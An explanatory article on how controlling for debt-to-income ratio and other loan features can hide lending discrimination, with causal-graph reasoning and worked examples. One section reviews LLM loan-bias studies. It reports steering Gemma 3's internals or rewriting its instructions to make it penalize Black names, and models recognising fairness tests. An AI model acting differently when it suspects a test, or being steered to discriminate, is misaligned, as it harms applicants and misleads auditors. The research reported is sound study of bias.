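# Bad controls in fairness audits of lending: when adjusting for debt-to-income ratio and other loan features hides discrimination

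## How lenders decide and how audits compare applicants

A fairness audit is a statistical check on whether a lender treats applicants of different races, sexes or other legally protected groups alike. In mortgage lending, the auditor usually compares denial rates. Raw denial rates are weak evidence of unequal treatment, because groups differ on average in income, debt and credit history, which lenders may lawfully consider. The auditor therefore compares applicants with the same loan features and checks whether denial rates still differ between groups. Loan features are the recorded facts about an applicant or loan that a lender uses to decide. Each variable the auditor holds fixed in this comparison is a control.

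An auditor can wrongly report discrimination by leaving out a feature that matters, or miss real discrimination by holding fixed a feature that discrimination has already altered. A bad control is one that moves the estimate away from the effect the auditor wants to measure. The same feature can be a good control in one audit and a bad one in another, depending partly on where the feature comes from.

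### From inquiry to decision

According to Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a US mortgage application usually starts with an inquiry. A loan officer or an online form suggests a loan programme and runs a quick screen, using the person's credit score (a summary of how reliably someone has repaid past debts) and the income and savings the person states. Some people with low scores or little savings give up at this stage and never apply.

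Those who go on file a formal mortgage application with pay stubs, tax returns and account statements. The loan officer helps with the paperwork but does not make the decision. The application goes into an automated underwriting system (AUS), software that recommends whether it meets a loan programme's standards. Three of these systems handle the vast majority of applications for government-backed loans. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, each have one. The third belongs to the Federal Housing Administration, which insures loans to people with small down payments. Fannie Mae's system, Desktop Underwriter, weighs the applicant's credit history, cash reserves, property type and two ratios that appear in every lending audit.

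The debt-to-income ratio (DTI) is monthly debt payments, including the payment on the loan applied for, divided by gross monthly income. In *What is a debt-to-income ratio?*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, gives the example of a person who pays $1,500 a month for a mortgage, $100 for a car loan and $400 for other debts. These payments total $2,000, which is 33% of a $6,000 monthly income. For an applicant, the $1,500 is the payment on a loan she does not have yet. Without it, her DTI would be $500 divided by $6,000, or about 8%. If she chooses a more expensive house with a $2,000 payment, her DTI rises to 42%, although her pay and past borrowing have not changed. If the lender counts only $5,000 of her income, for example because her overtime is undocumented, her DTI with the original loan is 40%.

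Those few points of DTI can decide whether a loan is approved. For manually underwritten loans, Fannie Mae's *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) sets a ceiling of 36%, or up to 45% for borrowers with a good enough credit score and reserves. Loans underwritten through its Desktop Underwriter software can reach 50%. Hollier (2026) reported in *Fannie's DU More Restrictive Than Freddie* that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis regard even the 50% cap as limiting credit more than regulation does. A federal rule from the CFPB (2013) generally requires lenders to consider eight factors before lending, including credit history and either DTI or the income left over after debts.

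The loan-to-value ratio (LTV) is the loan amount divided by the value of the property. A $240,000 loan on a $300,000 house has an LTV of 80%. If the appraiser values the same house at $280,000, the LTV is 86%, and the lender is less likely to recover the full loan if it has to sell the house.

The AUS recommendation is not binding. A human underwriter in a separate department makes the final decision, and Bhutta and colleagues list several reasons why it can differ from the software's recommendation. Many lenders add stricter standards, which the industry calls overlays. Income may fail verification, or the appraisal may come in low. An underwriter may also be more lenient than the software and forgive a blemish on a credit report if the applicant has a good explanation. So people exercise judgment both before the software runs, when staff assemble the figures, and afterward.

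### What the data record

Auditors can study all this with HMDA data, the records of US mortgage applications that lenders must report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. One stated purpose of the act's implementing rule, *Home Mortgage Disclosure (Regulation C)* (eCFR, 2011), is to help identify possible discriminatory lending patterns. For each application a lender generally reports the applicant's race, ethnicity, sex, age and income, the decision, and any reasons for denial. Since 2018 most of the larger lenders have also had to report the credit score, the DTI, the property value, the AUS result and a combined LTV, which counts every debt secured by the property. The 2025 data cover 4,782 institutions, according to FFIEC (2026), the council of federal bank regulators that publishes them.

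In HMDA data, lenders report the numbers they relied on in making the decision, which may not be the only numbers they had. In an example from the CFPB's official comments on the rule, a lender disregards an applicant's commissions because she has earned them for less than twelve months, so it leaves them out of the income it reports. A lender that obtains two or more valuations of a house reports the one it relied on. The DTI and LTV in the data therefore depend partly on the lender's choices, and an auditor who treats them as plain facts about the applicant is making an assumption.

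The data contain no information on cash reserves, time in the current job, or how well the applicant could document income and assets, all of which underwriters may consider.

### The standard audit regression

Dietrich (2003), an economist at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, described the usual method: control for all the relevant economic factors, then test whether race explains any pattern that remains. The OCC has used regression this way in selected examinations. In its simplest form the regression is

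Denied = a + b × Group + c × Features + error

where Denied is 1 if the lender turned the application down and 0 if not, Group is 1 for members of the group under study and 0 for the comparison group, and Features stands for the controls. The number of interest is b, the group coefficient. It is the average difference in the probability of denial between members of the two groups who have the same values of the controls. If b is 0.02, the lender denied members of the group 2 percentage points more often than comparable applicants. This is the adjusted denial gap.

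In a hypothetical example, 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants apply to one lender, and the auditor controls only for whether an applicant's debt-to-income ratio exceeds 36%.

| Applicants | DTI up to 36% | DTI above 36% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 of 800 denied (5%) | 50 of 200 denied (25%) | 90 of 1,000 denied (9%) |
| Black | 35 of 500 denied (7%) | 135 of 500 denied (27%) | 170 of 1,000 denied (17%) |

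The raw gap in denial rates is 8 percentage points. Within each DTI band it is 2 points, so b is 0.02. The other 6 points arise because half of the Black applicants have a high DTI, compared with a fifth of the White applicants, and a high DTI raises the chance of denial by 20 points in either group ((0.5 − 0.2) × 20 = 6).

Real audits use many more controls. Bhutta and colleagues analysed nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. They sorted credit score, loan-to-value ratio and debt-to-income ratio into bins and compared applicants in the same combination of bins. They also controlled for the automated underwriting system's recommendation, income, loan amount, county, month and lender. With these controls, the Black–White gap fell from about 9 percentage points to 2.

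What b can prove depends on which legal wrong the auditor is looking for. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. It does not require prejudice. Skanderson and Ritter (2014) explain in *Fair Lending Analysis of Credit Cards* that a difference in treatment counts as intentional if no credible, nondiscriminatory reason accounts for it. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a neutral rule that has no sufficient business justification. Even a rule that serves a legitimate business need can be illegal if the challenger shows an equally effective, less discriminatory alternative.

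Federal supervisors have recently narrowed their focus to disparate treatment. The OCC removed disparate impact from its handbook *Fair Lending* (2023) in July 2025, and the FDIC's *Consumer Compliance Examination Manual* (2025) has examiners look only for disparate treatment. Controls matter under both doctrines, though. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) notes that higher courts generally expect even a disparate impact plaintiff to compare qualified applicants, which comparing approval rates alone does not do.

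The usual concern about b is omitted-variable bias, the error that comes from failing to control for a factor that affects the decision and differs between groups. *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending* (Chernin, Oka and Oswald, 2025) gives the example of a lender that denies everyone with a recent bankruptcy. If recent bankruptcies are more common among minority applicants, their denial rate will be higher even though the lender applies the same policy to everyone. An auditor without bankruptcy records would find a positive b and might read it as disparate treatment.

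Whether it helps to add every available control depends on how each control's value was determined, and a regression table does not contain that information.

### Causal graphs

A causal graph shows which variables affect which others. Each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. A path is any chain of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. An open path makes the variables at its ends move together, and a closed path does not. Holding a variable fixed can open or close a path. The auditor wants to keep open the paths that make up the effect being measured and close all the others, and needs to know only three arrangements of arrows to do this.

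**Confounder.** A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them move together although neither causes the other. US law forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status. Suppose a lender obeys, but denies people with short credit histories. Young applicants are more often single, and they have also had less time to build a credit history:

marital status ← age → length of credit history → denial

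Single applicants will have a higher denial rate even at a lender that never looks at marital status, because age is linked to both marital status and denial. Holding age fixed closes this path, so the gap correctly disappears among applicants of the same age.

**Mediator.** A mediator is a variable through which a cause produces part of its effect. Suppose loan officers ask White applicants for proof of overtime pay and do not bother to ask Black applicants. The lender then records a lower income for a Black applicant with the same job, her DTI comes out at 40% where it should have been 33%, and the underwriter, who has never met her, turns her down:

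race → recorded DTI → denial

Holding DTI fixed closes this path too, but this path is how the discrimination occurs. When an audit compares Black and White applicants who both have a recorded DTI of 40%, the underwriter therefore appears completely even-handed.

**Collider.** A collider is a variable with two causes, which become associated when it is held fixed. A high credit score and large cash reserves both help an applicant get a favourable AUS recommendation:

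credit score → AUS recommendation ← cash reserves

If score and reserves are unrelated among all applicants, the path between them is closed as long as the auditor doesn't adjust for the software's recommendation. Among recommended applicants, however, those with low scores probably had large reserves to compensate, so low scores go with high reserves. Adjusting for a collider such as the recommendation opens the path, and so does restricting the data to one of its values. If one of the two causes is group membership, or something associated with it, the new association can distort the comparison between groups.

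Controlling for a confounder or a mediator closes the path that runs through it, while controlling for a collider opens the path. The regression calculation is the same in all three cases.

### One control, two histories

In the earlier table of 2,000 invented applicants, controlling for DTI reduced an 8-point gap to 2 points. At least two processes could have produced such data.

The Black applicants may have had more debt relative to their income when they applied, for reasons this lender didn't cause, and its staff may have recorded everyone's finances correctly. If so, an auditor testing for disparate treatment needs to control for DTI. Otherwise, the auditor would attribute 8 points to unequal treatment when the evidence supports 2.

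Alternatively, both groups may have arrived with the same finances, but loan officers failed to document overtime income for 300 of the Black applicants, which pushed their recorded DTI above 36%. In that case, the lender's conduct produced the whole 8-point gap, and controlling for DTI hides 6 of those points. The data are identical in both cases, so b is 0.02 in each.

Bhutta and colleagues take the reported features as given, and they acknowledge that this could mask discrimination if lenders give minority applicants less help in documenting income and so inflate their DTI. To check, they had to use a survey outside the HMDA data in which borrowers stated their own incomes. Minority home buyers were no more likely than White ones to report an income higher than the one their lender had recorded. This is some reassurance about income, but the survey covers only people who got their mortgages,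 so it misses applicants whom lenders turned down over a wrongly recorded DTI.

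## Whether debt-to-income ratio comes before or after the effect of race

If a lender's staff recorded every applicant's income and debts correctly, DTI doesn't reflect any wrongdoing by the lender, but it may still reflect the effects of race. A Black applicant may have a high DTI because employers underpaid her for twenty years, or because she borrowed for college when her parents could not help. A researcher studying how race affects access to mortgages could fairly object that comparing applicants with equal DTI leaves out much of the effect.

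Whether that objection is right depends on how the researcher defines the effect of race, particularly when the cause starts to act. DTI is a legitimate control if it was set before then, because a cause cannot change what came before it. If DTI was set later, it may be a mediator, and so a bad control.

### Race as the decision maker perceives it

Race is hard to study as a cause because experimenters can't assign it to people as they can a drug. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed studying the perception of race instead. Experimenters can change a perception, for example by changing the name on an application, and a perception begins at a definite time. In the blog post *Timing Is Everything*, Greiner dated the start of the treatment to the moment when the decision maker under study first perceives the trait.

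At a mortgage lender, an underwriter opens a file that a colleague prepared. The file already lists a debt-to-income ratio (DTI) of 40% when she infers the applicant's race from the name, so her perception cannot change that number. An auditor investigating the underwriter should therefore control for DTI, even if the colleague who prepared the file got it wrong.

An auditor investigating the whole lender has to start earlier, when the applicant first speaks to a loan officer. The officer forms an impression of her race, then decides whether to ask for proof of overtime pay and which loan to suggest. Both choices affect her DTI. Her salary and car loan predate the conversation, so her DTI combines things settled before and after it. If the audit instead treats race as a cause from birth onward, almost everything in DTI comes after the cause.

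| Cause under study | Status of DTI | What a comparison at equal DTI leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Race as the underwriter perceives it | Fixed earlier | Nothing the underwriter did |
| Race as the lender's staff perceive it from first contact | Partly a mediator | What staff did to the income record or the size of the loan |
| Race over a lifetime | Mediator | Unequal pay, wealth and borrowing |

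### Two decisions in a row

In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) built a statistical framework on the idea of perceived race. In their main example, a police officer arrests someone and writes a report, and a prosecutor then reads the report and decides whether to press charges. The officer may have discriminated in both the arrest and the report. A researcher can still measure discrimination by the prosecutor while controlling for the report, because the officer wrote it before the prosecutor perceived the arrested person's race.

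They call the quantity of interest the second-stage sample average treatment effect:

E[Y(b) − Y(w) | M = 1]

M = 1 marks the people who reached the second decision. Y(b) is the decision a person would get if the second decision maker perceived them as Black, and Y(w) is the decision they would get if perceived as White. E stands for the average. In a mortgage audit, M = 1 could mean that the file reached the underwriter, and Y could be 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval.

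Nobody observes both Y(b) and Y(w) for the same file, so the auditor must compare different people. Gaebler and colleagues show that this works under two conditions, subset ignorability and overlap. Subset ignorability requires that, among files that reached the second decision and have the same control values, perceived race is unrelated to the decisions the files would get under either perception. Overlap requires both groups to appear at every combination of control values. The auditor can then take the gap in decisions between the groups within each combination and average the gaps, weighting each by its combination's share of all files.

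In the previous section's invented data on 2,000 applicants, the gap is 2 percentage points in both DTI bands, so the weighted average is also 2. If DTI is the only thing besides race that affects the underwriter's decisions, her contribution is 2 points however the DTIs arose, even in the version where loan officers failed to document overtime for 300 Black applicants. The auditor would have to imagine changing perceived race at both stages to capture the 8 points that the lender as a whole produced in that version. Gaebler and colleagues call this the total effect.

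Subset ignorability fails if the second decision maker uses a factor that the researcher lacks and that differs between the groups. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of witness statements that prosecutors read but researchers never receive. In a mortgage audit, cash reserves could be such a factor, since HMDA data omit them. Measuring the effect of race only from the underwriter's review onward therefore removes the worry about controlling for DTI, but omitted-variable bias remains.

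The framework also works less well when one person makes every decision, because it is hard to imagine changing that person's perception of race halfway through. At a small lender where the same employee takes the application, calculates the DTI and decides whether to lend, an auditor cannot easily separate the last step from the first. The narrower question is easier to pose in mortgage lending, where separate underwriting departments are common.

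The starting point of an audit determines which events its measure of discrimination covers, and Gaebler and colleagues do not claim that the second decision, or any other point, is the right one. An auditor of the police could start with the arrest, the stop before it, or the choice of which neighbourhood to patrol. They argue that even birth is not a natural starting point, because the race of a child's parents mattered earlier.

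### Race over a lifetime

Epidemiologists have had the same argument about health. According to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, some researchers regard a person's income and social position as consequences of race in a racially stratified society, so adjusting for them removes part of race's effect. Socioeconomic position at birth may be a confounder, because earlier history shaped both it and the child's race. Position in adulthood, when DTI is measured, is more plausibly a mediator.

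A race coefficient can still have a causal meaning even if nobody can change race. In *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014) suggest imagining a change in the variable the regression adjusts for. If the regression adjusts for socioeconomic status early in life, the race coefficient can, under certain conditions, represent the inequality that would remain if the groups had the same distribution of early status. Their *Rejoinder* (2014) adds that the coefficient's meaning changes when the regression adjusts for status later in life.

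The invented mortgage data can be read the same way. If Black and White applicants had the same distribution of DTI, and a change in DTI had the effect on denials that the table suggests, the gap would shrink by 6 points, to 2. This estimate does not identify who caused the 6-point difference, so a regulator could not use it to prove that the lender discriminated. A legislature deciding where to spend money might still find it more useful than a finding about one underwriter.

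VanderWeele and Robinson also discuss a stronger interpretation, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of skin colour and other physical traits, the parents' physical traits, genetic background and cultural context. This interpretation requires that we can at least imagine changing all of these, and that we adequately control for confounding. A lender's records contain far too little information to support it.

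The economists Bohren, Hull and Imas draw a related distinction between direct and systemic discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating two people differently because of their group when everything else the decision maker knows about them is the same. Systemic discrimination occurs when equally qualified people from different groups have different characteristics on record, and the decision maker responds to those differences. Total discrimination combines the two.

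If loan officers failed to document overtime, the underwriter's 2 points are direct discrimination and the other 6 are systemic, because the applicants were equally able to pay and only their records differed. If the high DTIs are real, whether the 6 points are discrimination depends on what "equally qualified" means. They are not discrimination if it means equally able to repay now, but some of them could be if it means having done equal work, since an employer who underpaid an applicant also raised her DTI. An auditor therefore has to choose a standard of qualification as well as a starting point.

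### The objection that race cannot change on its own

All the definitions based on perception assume that one can change a decision maker's perception of race without changing anything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) reject this assumption in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*.

1. The effect of perceived race is the difference between two cases in which the decision maker perceives a different race and everything that is not part of that perception stays the same.
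2. A researcher must therefore say what belongs to the perception of race and what is separate from it.
3. Race is a social category built out of unequal relations between groups. To perceive someone as Black is to apply a set of associations and judgments, and not only to register skin colour or ancestry.
4. Those associations shape how the decision maker understands the rest of the case, so the perception of race is often impossible to separate from the perception of other features.
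5. Researchers who hold such features fixed are in practice relying on a view of what fair treatment requires, and they should state and defend it.

They illustrate the fourth step with an invented society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows two audiences a woman who waves a stick and moves her lips. She has a pointed hat and warts in the first version but not in the second. Her movements are identical, but the first audience sees a witch casting a spell and the second sees a woman talking to herself with a branch in her hand. It would be misleading to call the stick-waving a fixed feature that both audiences perceived the same way.

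Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also cite studies of real people in which distinctively Black names triggered beliefs about social class and criminal record. In one experiment they describe, people were more likely to see a push as violent when they thought the person pushing was Black. In another, participants were more likely to classify people as Black if those people wore low-status clothes, so signs of status also influence how people perceive race.

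An underwriter's belief about an applicant's income would be a bad control if perceived race influences that belief and the aim is to measure the whole effect of perceived race. For example, an underwriter might see two files with a DTI of 40%, both relying on overtime pay, and assume that the White applicant's overtime will continue but the Black applicant's will not. An auditor may control for DTI, which is the same in both files, but also controlling for the underwriter's written rating of "income stability" would hide the discrimination.

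*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) gives redlining as a historical case with the same structure. Lenders discriminated by refusing mortgages to borrowers from minority neighbourhoods, so an audit that compared applicants from the same neighbourhood would have found no discrimination.

Some philosophers and economists defend treating race as a cause by denying that a cause must be something an experimenter could manipulate. This answers the objection that nobody can change a person's race, but researchers must still specify what else would change if a person's race did. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, accept that race is socially constructed and propose separating it into elements that researchers can study individually, for example by measuring the effect of exposure to a racial cue. The drawback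 is that there is then no single effect of race, only the separate effects of elements such as a name, an accent or an address.

Another answer is to define the treatment as the cue itself. If an experimenter swaps one word on a loan file and the denial rate rises, the word caused the rise. Any assumptions the underwriter made about the applicant's overtime pay because of that word count as part of the effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the effect of a cue is different from the effect of perceiving race, and that the effect of perceived race should not be equated with the legal idea of disparate treatment. For a lender's audit, though, the effect of the cue is already informative, because a lender that denies more applicants when the file says "Black" should have to explain the difference, even if people disagree about what race is.

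The strongest part of the objection is its demand that researchers defend their choice of what to hold fixed, but that demand does not rule out causal analysis. Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, build that choice into their test of a bank's lending software. A regulator first decides which inputs are "allowed", meaning the bank may use them even though they are correlated with race or sex. The bank must show a business need for each. The software passes only if changing an applicant's race or sex never changes the decision while the allowed inputs stay fixed. If the regulator allows DTI, critics can see that decision and challenge it.

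### Changing only the race on a loan file

Experiments with large language models come close to the ideal of changing race and nothing else. A large language model is software trained on text to predict the next word, and it can answer questions about a document. Its only information about the applicant is the text it receives. An experimenter can submit the same loan file twice, changing only the stated race, which is impossible with a human underwriter who remembers the first file.

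Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, ran such an experiment from Lehigh University and Babson College. They took 1,000 real applications from the 2022 HMDA data and made six versions of each, combining two races (Black or White) with three credit scores (640, 715 or 790). They invented the scores because the public data omit them. Each file also listed the income, DTI, LTV, loan amount, property value and state. The model had to approve or deny the loan and choose an interest rate. The researchers then estimated

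Approved = β₁ × Credit score + β₂ × Black + loan effect + error

where the loan effect is a separate constant for each of the 1,000 original applications. It absorbs everything that the six versions share, including DTI, so β₂ compares a file only with its own copies.

Replacing the word "White" with "Black" lowered the approval rate from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo by 8.5 percentage points and raised the average interest rate by 0.35 points. A White applicant's credit score would have to be about 120 points lower to reduce approval as much. The penalty was larger for riskier loans, with an approval gap of about 15 points when DTI was one standard deviation above the average. If a lender's process has more than one stage, a loan officer who inflates a Black applicant's DTI also moves her into the range where this model penalized Black applicants most.

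When the test was repeated on eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that were available in April 2024, all eight recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants. Approval results varied more, partly because Meta's two models approved nearly everyone. Across the models, the average approval gap was equivalent to about 52 points of credit score. Adding an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap and cut its interest-rate gap by about 60%.

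Bowen and colleagues describe β₂ as the direct effect of disclosing race, the part that does not pass through the other loan features. A model might infer an applicant's race from her income, LTV or DTI, but that inference affects both versions of a file equally and drops out of the comparison. The design also avoids omitted-variable bias, since the model receives no information, such as reserves or bankruptcies, that the researchers lack. DTI is a good control here because the experimenters fixed it before they added race.

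For the same reason, the design cannot detect anything that happened to DTI earlier. Software that ignores race and denies every application with a DTI above 36% would deny 500 of the 1,000 Black applicants and 200 of the 1,000 White applicants in the invented files. Swapping the race on any file would change nothing, so the experiment would find an effect of zero whether the DTIs were accurate or loan officers had inflated 300 of them. It also would not test whether the 36% limit has a business justification or account for people who gave up before applying.

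The choice of cue matters too, as Sen and Wasow's account would suggest. When Bowen and colleagues replaced the stated race with a distinctively Black or White name, the approval gap shrank from 8.5 points to 1.3. When the only signal was the applicant's city, they found no significant approval gap, though interest rates were still 0.06 points higher in the cities with the largest Black population shares. A weaker signal could explain the difference, but cues also carry other information. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that one model, OLMo-2, never identified users as Black from African American dialect, yet its responses differed more by dialect than those of the other models in the study. Swapping cues can therefore produce a gap even when the model's own answers reveal no perception of race.

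### Later experiments

Results from other models are mixed. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) gave simulated loan applications to open models that were current in July 2024 and varied the applicants' stated race. In their simplest test, a model from the French company Mistral offered Black applicants higher interest rates when credit scores were low, and the difference faded above a score of about 650. The approval results are harder to interpret, because Cook and Kazinnik write that minority applicants were on average less likely to be approved, yet in this test the model was more confident about approving Black applicants with low scores than White ones.

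Newer models show smaller gaps or gaps in the other direction. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B favour minority applicants in loan approvals. In hiring, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports a 2.1-percentage-point gap against Black names in GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, but no significant gap against them in any model released from July 2024 onward.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reports the broadest recent test that includes lending. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, consumer credit and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and varied only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. The result is less conclusive for lending than for hiring. When models ranked credit applicants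 side by side, the test was too imprecise to rule out a penalty as large as the one an earlier study found in charitable aid.

These later studies do not repeat the Lehigh design, which stated race on real mortgage files, with 2026 models. A null result based on names should be compared with the 1.3-point gap that Bowen and colleagues found using names, not with their 8.5-point gap. Even so, the evidence gives little reason to expect the 2024 gaps in today's models. A lender that uses one would still need to test it with its own instructions.

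A lender should also be wary of assuming that a null result is permanent. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave open models 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in a racially associated name, and found no gap in approvals. They then measured how the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 differed between Black and White names, amplified that difference, and added it while the model processed new applications. At some layers, this reversed nearly all the decisions in one direction. They also found that another model could rewrite Gemma 3's instructions until it penalized Black names, even though the instructions never asked for a biased result.

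Being tested may also affect a model's answers. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models files side by side that were identical except for the applicant's name, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterward about the purpose of such a request, the models usually answered that it was a test of fairness or bias. They also tied files that differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that they were hiding a preference. To get informative rankings, Vohra and Ravikiran had to vary the quality of the applications too and balance it across races over many requests.

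## How controlling for a mediator removes discrimination from the result

An audit regression that holds debt-to-income ratio fixed misses anything the lender did to change that ratio beforehand, as do experiments that swap the race on a finished loan file. In simple cases, an auditor can calculate exactly how much discrimination the result leaves out.

### What makes a control bad

*Making Regression Make Sense*, a chapter of Angrist and Pischke's (2009) econometrics textbook, defines bad controls as variables that are "themselves outcome variables in the notional experiment at hand", meaning the experiment the researcher would run if it were possible. For an audit of a whole lender, that experiment would change how staff perceive an applicant's race from first contact and leave everything before that unchanged. If the recorded DTI would change as a result, it is an outcome of the experiment,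 like the denial, and shouldn't be used as a control. This restates the timing rule that a good control is fixed before the cause begins to act.

Their own example concerns college and pay. Suppose a lottery decides who goes to college, so that graduates and non-graduates are otherwise alike and comparing their earnings gives the effect of a degree. A degree also helps people get white-collar jobs. Because occupation is correlated with both education and pay, a researcher might control for it by comparing only graduates and non-graduates with white-collar jobs. But many of the graduates got those jobs because of the degree, while the non-graduates got them without one and are probably unusually able. The two groups are therefore no longer alike, and the comparison could show a pay gap even if a degree had no effect on anyone's pay.

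Angrist and Pischke also warn against treating the gap within occupations as the part of the effect that occupation does not explain. In survey data on American men, controlling for occupation lowered the estimated return to a year of schooling from about 9% to about 7%. They say the drop is hard to interpret because it could result from a change in which men are being compared.

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, judge a control more broadly, by whether it moves the estimate away from its target. They show that timing alone does not determine whether a control is bad. Suppose staff give a Spanish-language brochure to applicants they perceive as Hispanic, and the brochure does not affect the decision. The brochure comes after the cause, perceived ethnicity, but controlling for it only makes the estimate less precise. Conversely, some variables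 that come before the cause are bad controls.

The two definitions agree about mediators. Controlling for a mediator when estimating the total effect blocks part of that effect, which Cinelli and colleagues call overcontrol bias. The same control can be appropriate if the researcher wants only the effect that bypasses the mediator.

### The linear case

Suppose that two equations describe a lender. The first describes how applicants come to have the DTI on their files, and the second is the audit regression with DTI as its only feature:

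DTI = d + p × Group + error

Denied = a + b × Group + c × DTI + error

Here p is the effect of group on recorded DTI, and c is the effect of recorded DTI on the chance of denial. The direct effect, b, is whatever influence group has on denial by routes other than DTI. Assume for now that the errors are unrelated to group and to each other. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

Denied = (a + c × d) + (b + p × c) × Group + error

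The total effect of group on denial is therefore b + p × c, the direct effect plus the indirect effect through DTI. A regression of denial on group alone estimates this total. Once the auditor adds DTI to the regression, the group coefficient estimates only b, however large p × c is. If the lender discriminates only by distorting DTI, b is zero and the auditor finds no discrimination.

In the earlier table of 2,000 invented applicants, b was 2 points and p × c was the other 6.

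The same sum appears in econometrics as the formula for omitted-variable bias. As Angrist and Pischke give it, the coefficient without a control equals the coefficient with it, plus the effect of the omitted variable times its relationship to the included one. That product is p × c. They point out that the formula is mechanical and holds whether or not the regression with the control has a causal meaning. An auditor who sees the gap fall from 8 points to 2 therefore cannot tell from the drop alone whether the control removed a bias or hid discrimination.

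Leaving DTI out of the regression does not help much if the auditor controls for something computed from it. Imagine that another department turns each recorded DTI into a risk grade, which the underwriter never sees. The grade has no influence on the decision, but holding it fixed holds DTI partly fixed too. Cinelli and colleagues work out the result for linear relationships. If group affects denial only through DTI, the fraction of the effect that survives is

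(1 − r²) / (1 − q² × r²)

where q is the correlation between group and DTI, and r is the correlation between DTI and the grade. With q = 0.3 and r = 0.8, about 38% of the effect remains. An auditor could truthfully state that DTI was not among the controls and still have lost more than half of the discrimination.

### An example with overtime pay

Suppose a lender denies everyone whose recorded DTI is above 45%, and its applicants include 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people whose finances are the same across the two groups. In each group, 100 people have a true DTI above the limit. Underwriters count overtime pay for White applicants but ignore it for another 100 Black applicants, which pushes their recorded DTI above the limit too.

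The lender now denies 200 Black applicants and 100 White ones, or 20% and 10%. Since the groups' finances are identical, the lender's conduct accounts for the whole 10-point gap. But the lender approves everyone with a recorded DTI at or below 45% and denies everyone above it, so the denial gap after adjusting for recorded DTI is zero. The lender can truthfully say that it treated applicants with the same recorded DTI the same way.

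Suppose the underwriters also discriminate directly by denying 40 (5%) of the 800 Black applicants who pass the DTI test. Black denials rise to 240, and the true gap is 14 points.

| Applicants | White denials | Black denials | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded DTI up to 45% | 0 of 900 (0%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 5 points |
| Recorded DTI above 45% | 100 of 100 (100%) | 200 of 200 (100%) | 0 points |
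| True DTI up to 45% | 0 of 900 (0%) | 140 of 900 (15.6%) | 15.6 points |
| True DTI above 45% | 100 of 100 (100%) | 100 of 100 (100%) | 0 points |
| All | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 240 of 1,000 (24%) | 14 points |

An auditor who controls for recorded DTI averages the gaps in the first two rows, weighting each by the share of Black applicants with that recorded DTI. The result is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 points. This includes the 40 arbitrary denials but leaves out the 100 that came from ignoring overtime.

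Other weights barely change the result. Weighting by all applicants' DTI gives 4.25 points. An ordinary regression gives about 4.3 because, as Angrist and Pischke show, regression puts extra weight on bands where the two groups are closest to equal in number. No set of weights could give more than 5 points, because the result is an average of two gaps and the larger one is 5.

The next two rows of the table sort the same people by the DTI they would have had if the underwriters had counted everyone's income the same way. The weighted average is then 0.9 × 15.6, or 14 points, which is the right answer. So controlling for a correct DTI does no damage in this example, but controlling for the DTI on file removes 10 of the 14 points.

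The error can even reverse the sign of the result. Suppose the lender makes none of the 40 arbitrary denials, and a supervisor reviews the files above the limit, notices the missing overtime in half of the 100 wrongly recorded cases, and approves those 50 loans. The lender now denies 150 Black applicants and 100 White ones, so its conduct still raises the Black denial rate by 5 points. But among applicants with a recorded DTI above 45%, it denies 75% of the Black applicants and all of the White ones. Weighting by the Black applicants' DTI distribution gives an adjusted gap of 0.2 × (−25) = −5 points, in favour of Black applicants. As in the college example, equal recorded DTI did not mean equal finances, because half of the Black applicants above the limit were sound borrowers and none of the White ones were.

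### When recorded DTI stands in for the true one

Real groups of applicants seldom have identical finances, so an auditor cannot drop DTI and use the raw gap. The ideal control would be each applicant's true DTI before staff handled the file, but the auditor has only the recorded DTI, which reflects both the true figure and any effect staff had on it.

Angrist and Pischke call this situation proxy control. In their example, a researcher wants to control for ability before schooling but has only scores from a later test, which schooling raised. Controlling for those scores makes the effect of schooling look too small. If abler people also get more schooling, leaving ability out makes the effect look too large, so the true effect lies between the two estimates.

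The same algebra applies to lending. Let t be the difference between the groups' true average DTIs, and let p now be only the distortion that the lender's staff added.

- With no control, the gap is b + p × c + t × c.
- The lender's own contribution is b + p × c.
- With recorded DTI as a control, the gap is b.

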